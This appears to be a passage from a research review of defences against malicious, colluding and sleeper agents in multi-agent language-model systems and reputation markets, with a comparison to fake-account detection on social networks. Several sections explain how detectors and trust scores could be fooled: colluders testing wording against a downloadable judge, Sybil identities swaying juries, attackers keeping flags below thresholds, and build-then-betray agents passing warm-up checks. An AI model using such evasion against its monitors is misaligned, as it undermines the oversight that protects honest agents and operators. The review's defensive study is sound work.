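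The labels also limit the detector because they record whether an answer was right, not whether its author meant to mislead, so an honest mistake looks like an attack. Blocking a wrong answer may be useful in a debate whatever the author's intent, but a market that used the same scores to expel agents would punish incompetent agents as well as collusive ones.

### Reading a judge model's attention in A-Trust

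A-Trust (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *To trust or not to trust*) is based on a language model's attention mechanism and needs neither an interaction graph nor a comparison with other messages. As the model processes text, its attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. The model calculates these weights in many parallel units called heads, and the researchers found that different kinds of bad message activate different heads.

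The dataset built for A-Trust contains more than 20,000 messages. Each bad message has exactly one of six faults: false facts, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity or poor writing. A judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes the task, the previous discussion and then the message. For each attention head, A-Trust takes the geometric mean of the attention to the message's tokens and averages it over the model's layers. This gives 32 numbers per message, one for each head.

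Six small statistical models use these numbers to estimate the probability of each fault. If any estimate exceeds its threshold, the system discards the message. Facts were the hardest to judge. The estimate exceeded the threshold for a third of messages that had no factual fault, so He and colleagues sent borderline cases to a second model with web search.

A-Trust was tested on four attacks, none of which had supplied its training data. It detected 77–90% of malicious messages, and more than 80% in most settings. A language model asked directly to rate the messages detected 50–68%. A-Trust also flagged 7–10% of messages in clean runs, counting only questions that the team answered correctly. The rate could be higher for honest agents that make mistakes, because A-Trust looks for false facts and faulty logic, among other things.

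Filtering also made teams slightly less accurate when there was no attack. He et al. report a loss of less than 2 points, but in their results it was 4.1 points for fully connected teams on programming tasks.

The system can also keep a record of each agent's messages. In one experiment, it removed any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. This rule removed every attacker and no honest agent, but these attackers misbehaved constantly. The rule would almost never remove an agent that attacked on only half of its questions, because even perfect detection would flag little more than half of its messages.

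### Why message checks can survive a dishonest majority

He and colleagues also tried A-Trust on fully connected teams of four agents with one, two or three compromised. Detection fell slightly as the number of compromised agents rose.

| Compromised agents, physics questions | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages detected, by attack | 81–88% | 78–86% | 76–84% |
| Clean messages flagged | 9.6% | 12.4% | 14.8% |
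| Tasks refused under a refusal attack, no defence | 94.6% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Tasks refused under a refusal attack, with A-Trust | 23.5% | 26.1% | 28.4% |

The refusal attack alters messages so that the team declines to do its task. The other three attacks make agents give wrong answers. When three agents were compromised, leaving honest agents in the minority, these three attacks raised the error rate from 46% in the clean runs to 70–77% without a defence. With A-Trust, the error rate was 49–54%, so the defence prevented most of the increase.

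Counting endorsements fails when most agents support a wrong answer. If three of four agents do so, the wrong answer wins by three votes to one. Detectors that look for outliers have the same weakness, because the majority determines what counts as normal. Pan and colleagues state that they assume most agents are honest.

A message check applies the same standard to each message, however many agents agree with it. Suppose a team has m dishonest and h honest agents, and the check removes a share d of malicious messages and a share f of honest ones. On average, honest messages outnumber malicious ones after filtering if

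h × (1 − f) > m × (1 − d)

With three compromised agents and one honest one, filtering at the measured rates leaves about 0.85 honest messages and 0.5 to 0.7 malicious ones per round. If the check catches 80% of malicious messages (d) and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones (f), it can tolerate up to 4.5 compromised agents for each honest one.

This calculation gives averages, which are less informative about agents that coordinate. Colluders could search for one wording that passes the check and all use it, so that the check would let through either all three messages or none. A-Trust also reads the previous discussion before it judges a message, so a majority could try to influence the check by filling that discussion with false claims. He and colleagues consider it unrealistic for attackers to have access to the trust scores and did not test this case. On an open market, however, attackers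 could practise on their own copy of the judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, because anyone can download it.

SentinelNet's scores could in principle still work with a dishonest majority for the same reason, but its ranking rule can leave dishonest agents unblocked. If k is 3 and five of eight agents are dishonest, at least two of the five remain unblocked in the first round even with perfect scores. Feng and Pan acknowledge that adversarial majorities could expose fundamental limits, but did not test any.

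### Comparing the detectors

The tests differ in their attacks, teams and measures, so the table does not rank the five detectors. The third column covers attacks absent from the detector's training data. For BlindGuard, XG-Guard and A-Trust, that includes every attack in their main tests.

| Detector | Training data | Results on attacks absent from training | Largest team tested |
|---|---|---|---|
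| G-Safeguard | Labelled attacks | AUC of 60–64% | 80 |
| BlindGuard | Honest discussions, some with added noise | AUC of 60–94% | 50 |
| XG-Guard | Honest discussions | AUC of 87–100% | 8 (inferred) |
| SentinelNet | Labelled good and misleading answers | 83–88% of team answers correct | 8 |
| A-Trust | Messages with labelled faults | 77–90% of malicious messages detected | 6 |

G-Safeguard's low figure comes from a test in which Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks, using the same set of questions. Its AUC was about 95% when it was trained on memory attacks. BlindGuard reached 73–79% in the same test, so the advantage of labelled data disappeared once the type of attack changed. SentinelNet was less affected by unfamiliar attacks. After three rounds, its teams answered 83–88% of questions correctly under them, compared with 90–94% under familiar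 ones.

Results for the same detector also vary widely between studies. Feng and Pan measured an accuracy of 68–73% for G-Safeguard, far below its AUC of almost 99% in the comparison by Pan and colleagues. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but the gap would also be expected if the attacks matched the training data in one study and not in the other. For the same reason, G-Safeguard's near-tie with GroupGuard is weak evidence of how either would perform against a new form of collusion.

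The studies of BlindGuard and XG-Guard give no false positive rates, but their results allow an estimate. If a detector flags three agents and three are compromised, every attacker it misses means one honest agent wrongly flagged. The published figures fit AUC values calculated from these flags over about 60 discussions, each with five honest agents and three attackers. On that reading, the average results in the comparison by Pan and colleagues correspond to the following rates:

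| Detector | Attackers caught | Honest agents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 98% | 1% |
| XG-Guard | 94% | 3% |
| BlindGuard | 73% | 16% |

These rates hold only when the number of flags matches the number of attackers. In a team of eight honest agents, a detector that must flag three has a false positive rate of 37.5%. In a market with 20 colluders, it would miss at least 17. Miao and colleagues also tested BlindGuard with a score threshold instead of a fixed number of flags. Attack success was similar in most cases but rose from 9% to 16% for memory attacks in star-shaped networks. They do not report how many honest agents the threshold flagged, which is the most important figure for use in a market.

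Team size affects a detector's running time as well as its accuracy. In BlindGuard's tests, a three-round discussion took 0.56 minutes with the detector and 0.53 without it. SentinelNet added about 5% to the length of each round, but its work grows with the square of the team's size because each agent scores all the others. A team of eight needs 56 scores per round, and a team of 80 needs 6,320. A-Trust took 0.41 seconds per message, compared with almost 12 seconds when the researchers asked a language model for ratings. Web searches for doubtful facts would take additional time.

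Changing the agents' model affected detection less than it affected the damage caused by missed attackers. A-Trust detected 79–89% of malicious messages when the agents ran on GPT-4o, although the judge was still the much smaller Llama model. Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard's AUC stayed similar when the agents ran on the weaker Qwen3-8B. But these agents were easier to mislead, and in a randomly linked network the attack success rate reached 46% with BlindGuard, compared with 75% without a defence and 21% with G-Safeguard. None of these studies used agents as capable as those available in 2026. *SAIGuard* (2026) still uses all three graph detectors as baselines.

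### Tests against coordinated attackers

Of the five original studies, only *BlindGuard* includes a test described as collusion. One compromised agent writes something irrelevant to attract the detector's attention, while the others mislead the team more subtly. After three rounds in chain, star and random networks, 17–19% of agents gave wrong answers with BlindGuard, compared with 20% with G-Safeguard and 31–36% with no defence. Miao and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness to decoys. However, the largest gap between the two detectors was 2.7 percentage points, or about eight answers if the test again used 60 discussions.

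The decoy also had little chance of succeeding, because BlindGuard could flag three agents and only three were compromised. Flagging the decoy still left a flag for each of its two partners. A harder test would include more decoys than the detector can flag. The compromised agents did not endorse one another either.

Miao and colleagues separately tested attackers that imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC was between 76% and 84%, close to its results for the ordinary attack. This is better evidence of robustness, although the attackers' instruction stayed the same even after they were caught.

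Feng and Pan did not test collusion, but they argue that each agent's independent evaluation of messages limits what a false consensus can achieve. However, every agent runs a copy of the same trained detector, so a message that deceives one is likely to deceive the others. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues report a test of secret coordination, and He and colleagues compromised several agents at once without giving them a joint plan. The best evidence on how G-Safeguard handles colluding pairs therefore comes from the later work of Tao and Luo and their colleagues, who used G-Safeguard as a baseline.

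All of these experiments concern misleading statements in a discussion. The five translation agents that buy small jobs from one another might write nothing false. Their messages would be ordinary orders and deliveries, and the deception would lie in who trades with whom and how often. The three graph detectors use links mainly to choose which agents' messages to compare, and A-Trust and SentinelNet do not analyse the pattern of links. These detectors' high detection rates are therefore not direct evidence that they would find such a ring.

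## Experiments on agents that earn trust and then betray it

Most attackers in the experiments so far lied from their first message. Three studies from 2026 also tested defences for teams of language models against attackers that earn trust before betraying it.

### How DynaTrust keeps an agent's record

*DynaTrust* describes a defence for teams of agents that write software together. It targets sleeper agents, which work normally until a trigger appears. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1.0, the maximum. Whenever one agent sends another an instruction, a small language model called the fast auditor reads it first. The auditor forwards clearly harmless instructions and sends the rest to a jury.

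The jury consists of agents whose roles suit the task and whose trust scores are high enough. Each juror rates the instruction's risk from 0 to 1 and states its own confidence. A rating above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful. The system then calculates

risk = Σ TⱼCⱼDⱼ / Σ TⱼCⱼ

where Tⱼ is juror j's trust score, Cⱼ is its confidence, and Dⱼ is 1 for a harmful vote and 0 otherwise.

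The verdict also changes the sender's trust score, which is a version of the Beta score. A harmful verdict adds Ψ times as much bad evidence as a safe verdict adds good evidence. The researchers call this method Bayesian trust smoothing, and it is meant to keep an honest agent from being removed for one mistake. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts all the agent's links and replaces it with a replica that has the same role but an empty memory and a clean trust record.

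The DynaTrust experiments covered 20 combinations of four agent frameworks and five models. They used five ordinary programming tasks for each harmful request. Some of the coding agents were sleepers, which sent malicious instructions or code once triggered.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
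| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

These figures leave out attacks that the underlying model refused by itself. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7%. Strict isolation stopped slightly more attacks than DynaTrust but prevented almost a fifth of the harmless work.

A further test measured how much the agents' records contributed. With trust updates switched off, the system blocked an average of 80% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.6% of harmless tasks. With them on, it blocked 92% and wrongly flagged 2.4%. This is the study's best evidence that a record adds something to checks on individual instructions. It is unclear why combining the jury and the auditor roughly doubled the share of attacks blocked, since the jury alone blocked 41% and the auditor mainly decides which instructions the jury sees.

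### What full trust and a clean copy concede

In a case study of 100 turns, 20 of them attacks, one sleeper agent kept its place for a long time. Its trust score dropped sharply after attacks at turns 7 and 34, recovered a little each time, and fell below 0.3 only at turn 69. This result does not fit the paper's claim that one malicious action can "trigger a rapid trust collapse".

The delay occurs because DynaTrust's formula has no trust decay, so good evidence keeps accumulating. The researchers do not give a value for Ψ, so the figures here assume it is 10 and that each agent starts with one unit of good evidence. After five safe instructions, two harmful verdicts take an agent's score below 0.3. After 50 safe instructions it takes 12 harmful verdicts, and after 500 it takes 117. An attacker that keeps harmful verdicts below about 19% of its total verdicts can stay indefinitely. The jury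 may still block each instruction it recognises as harmful, but every attack it misses counts as safe and raises the attacker's score.

A starting score of 1.0 lets honest newcomers work immediately, which is reasonable in a team whose owner created every agent. In an open market, it would reward whitewashing and let new identities sit on juries. Suppose two established jurors, each with a trust score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.6, vote that an instruction is harmful. Three new Sybil identities, each with a trust score and claimed confidence of 1.0, vote that it is safe. The calculated risk is 0.26, compared with 0.4 if all votes counted equally. *DynaTrust* acknowledges that colluding jurors could defeat its checks, but its experiments did not include any.

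Replacing an agent with a clean copy works well if the attacker corrupted the agent's memory. If the fault lies in the role instructions, or in a model that the copy also uses, the copy inherits the fault but not the bad record. In the case study, the copy had a trust score of about 0.95 within a few turns. Replacement also requires the system's owner to control the agent's software, so a market cannot make a clean copy of an agent that belongs to someone else.

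### MiniRep and the evidence of the current answer

A good record is most dangerous when it determines how much an agent's vote counts. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with ten agents that have to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records give (3, 1). If past work has earned each malicious agent a weight of 0.9 and each honest agent 0.35, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.45.

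MiniRep adjusts the weights before the vote. It rates the quality of each answer from 0 to 1, normally basing three-quarters of the rating on a small verifier model and the rest mainly on how well the answers agree. Another small model looks for signs of an attack, such as a false claim that everyone already agrees. The adjusted weight is

w = w_hist × exp(3(q − q_med) − 8r) × m

where w_hist is the weight from the agent's record, q is the quality of its current answer, q_med is the median quality, r is a risk penalty, and m covers further penalties for flagged or recently suspicious agents.

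If the three wrong answers score 0.3 below the median and nobody receives a risk penalty, each attacker's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.37. The attackers' total weight is then 1.1, and the correct answer wins. If MiniRep also flags an attacker, r is at least 0.9 and m is at most 0.01. That attacker's weight then falls to less than a hundred-thousandth of what it was, however good its record.

### Capping agents that share a model

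Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. MiniRep therefore limits the combined weight of m agents on one model to

p × (1 + 0.15(√m − 1))

where p is the largest weight of any agent in the group. Three equally trusted agents on one model together count for at most 1.11 times as much as one of them. A hundred count for 2.35 times as much, and 10,000 for about 16 times. This greatly weakens an attacker that runs many Sybil identities on a single model, although the limit keeps growing with their number, unlike a flow bound.

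The cap can also harm honest agents. Suppose all ten agents have the same record, seven honest agents share a popular model, and three attackers use three different models. The cap limits the honest agents' combined weight to 1.25 times that of one agent, while the attackers' combined weight stays at 3 times. The attackers then win the vote unless the quality and risk ratings stop them.

The rule also requires knowing which model each agent uses. Zhang and colleagues knew this because they had set up the agents themselves, and they suggest that a registry could supply the information in a managed market. But a registry may hold only what owners declare, so an attacker could run every identity on one model and register each under a different model. The experiments did not test false declarations.

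### How MiniRep compared with older scores

The researchers used 100 tasks from each of three datasets: MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval Pro (programming) and GoEmotions (labelling the emotions in short texts). Three of the ten agents were malicious. Combining seven attacks, four mixtures of strong and weak models and four choices of malicious agents gave 112 attack conditions per dataset.

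In three attacks, the malicious agents coordinated their answers. They submitted the same random wrong answer, searched for the most damaging one, or gave different arguments for the same false conclusion. Two more were build-then-betray attacks that began after 30 honest tasks. In one, all three agents attacked every time, while in the other only a selected subset did. The remaining two made small changes to honest answers, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

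The comparison included seven other methods. The table shows three of them, with average scores in percent. Exact match on GoEmotions requires every label to be right, while F1 gives partial credit.

| Task and condition | Equal votes | EigenTrust | Beta score | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, no attack | 59.25 | 56.00 | 55.25 | 66.75 |
| MATH, attacked | 43.75 | 42.01 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro, no attack | 79.50 | 76.50 | 76.75 | 77.75 |
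| HumanEval Pro, attacked | 51.75 | 77.92 | 73.87 | 78.15 |
| GoEmotions exact match, no attack | 18.50 | 17.75 | 21.50 | 21.75 |
| GoEmotions exact match, attacked | 10.71 | 12.42 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| GoEmotions F1, no attack | 36.42 | 35.32 | 35.89 | 34.42 |
| GoEmotions F1, attacked | 27.89 | 28.53 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

MiniRep did best on MATH, where it beat all seven other methods in 84 of the 112 attack conditions. The Beta score came second on average. Attacks there lowered MiniRep's result by 4.80 points and the Beta score's by only 0.88, so MiniRep's lead over it was larger without an attack. This suggests that much of the lead comes from recognising good answers rather than resisting attackers. All the methods with a memory received the verifier's ratings, but only MiniRep used them before choosing an answer. The comparison has no version that uses the verifier without any record, so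 it does not show how much reputation contributed.

The other results were mixed. Without an attack, equal voting beat MiniRep by 1.75 points on HumanEval Pro and by 2 points on GoEmotions F1. Under attack, MiniRep and EigenTrust scored almost the same on HumanEval Pro, and the Beta score was ahead on GoEmotions F1. When all ten agents ran on weaker models, the Beta score was also slightly ahead on MATH, with 36.04% to 35.71%.

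Zhang and colleagues gave EigenTrust the verifier's ratings as if every agent had made them, rather than having the agents rate one another. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the algorithm resists mutual endorsement. On MATH, EigenTrust did no better than equal voting, probably because it sets negative opinions to zero. If the verifier's ratings of every agent average below one half, all the agents end up with the same weight.

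The eight build-then-betray tests that the researchers analysed in detail used HumanEval Pro and a mixture of seven strong and three weak agents. MiniRep beat the best other method in five, tied in two and lost in one. Its winning margins were 1 to 3 points, or one to three tasks. In the four tests where all the attackers turned at once, the final scores were as follows:

| Method | Tasks solved |
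|---|---|
| Equal votes | 45–48% |
| Beta score | 75–80% |
| EigenTrust | 78–81% |
| MiniRep | 81–82% |

Most of the protection therefore came from updating a score after each task, which the older methods also did. But all these scores had an advantage that a real market would lack, because the number of agents they could exclude matched the number of attackers, which was three. Once they had warmed up, the methods with a memory chose seven of the ten agents for each vote. MiniRep's detector also flagged at most three agents per task.

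That detector would be a poor basis for expelling agents, because it flagged about 35% of malicious answers and 9% of the others on MATH, and about 10% and 5% on HumanEval Pro. MiniRep worked mainly by giving less weight to answers that looked weak, whoever wrote them. It held up against unfamiliar attacks on MATH, with an accuracy of 61.0% and 62.4% against the two attacks absent from the screening models' training data, compared with 62.1% against the other five.

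MiniRep was designed for debates but was tested without any discussion. Each agent submitted an answer, and every method then combined the same stored answers. The experiment therefore does not measure a trusted attacker's ability to persuade honest agents to change their answers, which is an important advantage.

### How one insistent agent sways a team

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied persuasion with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in groups. As *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) explains, it extends a simpler model by DeGroot in which each person repeatedly averages their own opinion with their neighbours'. Friedkin and Johnsen added stubbornness, a constant pull back towards the opinion each person started with:

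bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief in round t, sᵢ is its initial belief and γᵢ is its stubbornness. Its resistance to peers, αᵢ, measures how much of its current belief it keeps, and wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. The weights each agent gives its neighbours add up to 1.

Take three agents that can all talk to one another. Two are honest and start with no belief in a wrong answer. The third is an attacker that insists on it and never changes its mind. Each honest agent has a stubbornness of 0.2 and a resistance of 0.5, and gives equal weight to the other two agents. After one round, each honest agent's belief in the wrong answer is

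0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.2

It rises to 0.32 after two rounds, 0.39 after three, and eventually settles at 0.5. By then, the honest agents are also influencing each other with a belief that came from the attacker. If they had no stubbornness, both would end up fully convinced.

To see whether language models behave like this, Abedini and colleagues had them report their beliefs over ten rounds of discussion. The model explained 85–98% of the variation in these reports for the six language models tested. When the researchers fitted it to the first seven rounds and predicted the last three, it explained 77–97%. Beliefs often settle before round ten, which makes the last rounds easier to predict. A fairer test would compare the model with the assumption that beliefs stay the same after round seven, but the researchers don't give that comparison alongside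 these figures.

The attack's success also depended on the attacker's position in the network. The researchers measured success as the share of honest agents that changed from a right answer to a wrong one, counting only questions that all honest agents got right without an attacker. In teams of six, the rate was 65% when the attacker was at the centre of a star-shaped network, 33% when all agents could talk to each other, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star.

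### Three protections and their costs

According to the model, a team could be protected by adding honest agents, making agents more stubborn or resistant, or reducing the weight they give to the attacker. The table shows each defence applied to the three-agent example.

| Change | Honest agents' final belief in the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Nine honest agents instead of two | 18% |
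| Stubbornness of 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 20% |
| Weight on the attacker of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 17% |

The experiments mostly agreed with the predictions. Attack success generally fell as teams grew from four to eight agents, although adding agents helped less when the attacker was at the centre of a star network. Instructions to be more stubborn and persuasive also tended to help, but the smallest model, Ministral-3-14B, remained very vulnerable.

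Each protection has a drawback. Adding agents requires more computing. The stubbornness that protects agents from being misled also makes them harder to correct. If the insistent agent in the example were right and the other two wrong, a stubbornness of 0.5 would leave them only 20% convinced of the truth. Lowering the attacker's weight avoids both problems, but it requires identifying the attacker. It also cannot protect agents at the edge of a star from an attacker at the centre, because they hear from nobody else and the attacker's weight in the model is therefore always 1.

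### When an attacker can prepare for the test

Abedini and colleagues assigned the weights with test questions. A central owner knows the right answers to some questions and scores each agent on them. It then adds the scores to the agents' messages and tells the recipients to follow the agents with high trust instead of the majority. The researchers compared three versions:

- **Warm-up** sets each score to the square of the agent's accuracy on ten initial questions, then leaves it unchanged.
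- **Random checks** start every agent at 0.5 and update the scores on a random 20% of the later questions.
- **Warm-up with random checks** combines the two.

They then introduced a build-then-betray attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three network shapes and two sets of questions.

| Model | No trust scores | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker prepared | Warm-up with random checks, attacker prepared |
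|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The scores helped against an unprepared attacker in all but one case. The researchers write that attack success fell for every model, but with random checks it rose from 10% to 16% for MiniMax.

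Against the prepared attacker, trust scores that never changed raised the average attack success rate from 22% without scores to 73%, because the honest agents were instructed to follow the agent that had earned the most trust. Adding random checks brought the average back to 22%, though two models were better protected than without scores and three were worse protected. These results support the combination only as a repair for the damage that the warm-up caused, although Abedini and colleagues present it as an effective countermeasure.

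The prepared attacker was also fairly crude. Once its attack began, it defended a wrong answer from the start, which random checks could detect. The owner scores only the answer that an agent gives before the discussion starts, so a subtler attacker could give a correct initial answer to every question, keep a perfect score, and argue for a wrong answer from the next round onwards.

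## Evidence from fake-account and fake-review detection on human platforms

Social networks were trying to detect fake accounts and paid ratings long before AI agents began to rate one another, and several defences proposed for agents borrow from that work. The work also dealt with real attackers, not ones scripted by researchers. But those attackers used ordinary accounts on sites built for people, so the results are a useful precedent but don't measure how well the defences work in agent markets.

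Three methods stand out because their designers published tests on real data. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) introduced SybilRank, which looks for accounts with few friendships with real people. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) searched Facebook for groups that like the same pages at the same times. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) searched for dense blocks, in which many raters rate the same targets.

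| Method | Data | Size | Sample checked by hand | Share found fake or deceitful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SybilRank | Tuenti friendships, August 2011 | 11.3 million accounts, 1.42 billion links | 100 accounts from each 50,000 in the ranking | About 90% of the lowest 200,000 |
| CopyCatch | Facebook Likes, groups caught in February 2013 | Up to 10.4 billion Likes in speed tests | 22 groups | All 22 |
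| FRAUDAR | Twitter follows, July 2009 | 41.7 million accounts, 1.47 billion links | 125 followers and 125 followed accounts | 57% and 40% |

The last column gives precision, the share of flags that were right. None of the three papers reports what share of the platform's fakes its method missed.

### SybilRank and short walks from trusted accounts

Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, employed 14 people to review accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. SybilRank was meant to give them a list with a higher proportion of fake accounts.

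In SybilRank, the operator first checks a few accounts by hand and divides a fixed amount of trust among the genuine ones. In each round, every account passes on all its trust, split equally among its friends. The process stops after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the network's size. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result, and reviewers start with the lowest-ranked accounts.

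Suppose three real users are all friends with one another, as are three fake accounts, and one friendship connects a real user to a fake. If a real user with no fake friends starts with 100 units of trust, then after three rounds the real users have between 8.3 and 14.6 units per friend, while each fake has 2.8. If the rounds continued indefinitely, all six would end up with 7.1 units per friend. Stopping early works because trust takes time to cross the few links between real users and fakes.

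Unlike SybilRank, EigenTrust keeps returning to its pre-trusted list and runs until the scores settle. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, fake accounts improved their EigenTrust ranking by adding links among themselves. They gained nothing from such links under SybilRank, which divides trust by the number of friends. The links even made them easier to find, because friendships with real users then made up a smaller share of their connections.

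On Tuenti, all of the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, and so were all 100 sampled from the lowest 50,000. Precision stayed around 90% up to the 200,000th account, then dropped to about 50% and soon to 10%. The roughly 180,000 fakes among the lowest 200,000 accounts made up only 1.6% of the network, so a graph method can be precise even when its targets are rare. The experiments on small agent teams could not show this. The remaining 20,000 or so accounts were only about 0.2% of Tuenti's real users, but that is still far too many to suspend automatically, so Cao and colleagues recommend manual inspection.

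The fake accounts that escaped detection had befriended many real people. Cao and colleagues estimated their number but could not publish it for confidentiality reasons. They also excluded very new users before ranking, because genuine newcomers have few friends and would look fake. In a new market of agents, that step could exclude most of the participants.

Boshmaf (2016) describes a later test at Tuenti of Íntegro, a method that also predicts which real users are likely to fall for fakes. Íntegro's precision was up to an order of magnitude higher than SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been around 10% or lower in at least part of that comparison. The 90% figure from 2011 therefore applies only to the bottom of one list, on one network at one time.

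### CopyCatch and groups that act in lockstep

A Facebook user can like a page only once, so anyone selling Likes needs many accounts. Accounts are hard to obtain, so sellers reuse them for many customers. CopyCatch looks for the resulting pattern, which Beutel and colleagues call lockstep behaviour. In this pattern, at least n users all like the same m or more pages, and the Likes for each page fall within a set period. A looser version also catches users who match on most of the pages.

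Facebook keeps its real limits secret. As an illustration, Beutel and colleagues use a rule that forbids 20 users from Liking the same five pages if the Likes on each page fall within one week. Under this rule, a seller with 1,000 accounts who serves 100 customers one at a time can use every account for the first four pages, but only 19 for each of the other 96. That makes 5,824 Likes at once instead of 100,000. After that, each page can gain fewer than 20 a week. Waiting a month before serving the next customer doesn't help, because each page has its own time window.

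This calculation assumes that Facebook catches every forbidden group and that the seller uses this simple method. A cleverer seller could spread the Likes so that no 20 accounts Like the same five pages. Nobody knows the best way to do this, because it amounts to a graph theory problem that has been open since 1951.

Finding these groups exactly is computationally hard, so CopyCatch searches outwards from randomly chosen Likes. It collects users who liked the same page at about the same time and looks for other pages they have in common. It then adjusts the set of pages and the time windows to fit the group better, and repeats. Facebook's version runs many of these searches in parallel.

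The manual check in February 2013 found that all 22 sampled groups had produced Likes by deceit, but with a sample that small, up to about 13% of all flagged groups could still have been innocent. Only five of the sampled groups came from fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions caused 13, and the other four involved malware, stolen passwords or trickery, so most of the groups ran on real people's accounts. Facebook removed some of the users' recent Likes and barred them from liking pages for a month.

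The same thing could happen to agents. If many honest agents install the same compromised tool, they may all start endorsing the same sellers, and a market that expelled the agents would be punishing the victims. Temporarily limiting their endorsements would stop the damage while harming them less.

When CopyCatch searched the same data repeatedly, only about 13% of the users caught after the eleventh run were new. It had evidently found most of the groups that fit its definition, but this figure would not include sellers who stayed below the limits. The number of users caught also fell over about three months. Beutel and colleagues read this as a decline in fraud, though sellers may have learned to avoid detection. A related system, SynchroTrap, clusters accounts that repeatedly do similar things at around the same time. *Uncovering large groups of active malicious accounts*, published in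 2014, reports that SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts at Facebook and Instagram within one month.

### FRAUDAR and dense blocks

Sellers of fake reviews often have their accounts review popular products as well, so that the accounts look normal. Hooi and colleagues call this camouflage and designed FRAUDAR to resist it. For a group S of reviewers and products, the score is

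g(S) = (Σ 1/ln(dⱼ + 5)) / |S|

The sum covers every review a member of the group has written about a product in the group. |S| is the total number of reviewers and products in the group. The term dⱼ is the number of reviews product j has received from anyone, so a review of a popular product counts for less.

Suppose four fake reviewers each review the same three products, which nobody else has reviewed. Each product has four reviews, so each review has a weight of 1/ln 9, or 0.455. The group's score is 12 × 0.455 / 7 = 0.780. For camouflage, all four also review a bestseller, whose other 996 reviews come from honest customers who reviewed nothing else. Because the bestseller has 1,000 reviews, each one has a weight of only 0.145.

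FRAUDAR starts with all the reviewers and products in the market and repeatedly removes whichever one contributes least to the sum. It removes the honest customers first, then the bestseller.

| What is left | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 reviewers and four products | 0.150 |
| Four fake reviewers, their three products and the bestseller | 0.755 |
| Four fake reviewers and their three products | 0.780 |
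| Three fake reviewers and the three products | 0.683 |

FRAUDAR returns the group with the highest score, which here is exactly the fraudulent one. Hooi and colleagues prove that this procedure always finds a group with at least half the best possible score.

The camouflage fails because reviews of the bestseller fall outside the group, so they change neither the sum nor the number of members. This depends on weighting each review by the product's popularity. If the weight were based on the reviewer's total number of reviews instead, 100 camouflage reviews from each fake account would cut the group's score from 0.824 to 0.366.

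Honest reviews of the promoted products, however, do lower the group's score, which would fall to 0.365 if each of the three products also had 100 honest reviews. Hooi and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that fake ratings make up at least a certain share of the ratings each customer of the fraud receives, and they set that share at half in their calculations. Many satisfied clients would hide the five colluding translation agents in the same way.

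On Twitter, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts in which 68% of all possible follows existed, or almost 12 million. The researchers mixed a sample of these accounts with unflagged ones and, without knowing which were which, labelled accounts as fraudulent if they linked to scams, behaved like bots, or had been deleted or suspended. They labelled 57% of the flagged followers and 40% of the flagged followed accounts as fraudulent, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers. The rates for flagged accounts are clearly higher, but the label also covers some accounts that had nothing to do with the block.

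Better evidence comes from tweets advertising two services for gaining followers. These tweets appeared on 41% of the sampled followers' accounts, 26% of the followed accounts and almost none of the unflagged accounts. The paper's claim that most detected accounts had such tweets is true only for followers whose profiles were still available, 62% of whom had them.

### Campaigns written by language models

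All three field checks predate large language models, which can easily reword every message and vary its timing. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects detectors of coordinated activity. They collected all 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, about a fifth of which concerned the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They then inserted campaigns written by a language model, so they knew exactly which messages belonged to each campaign.

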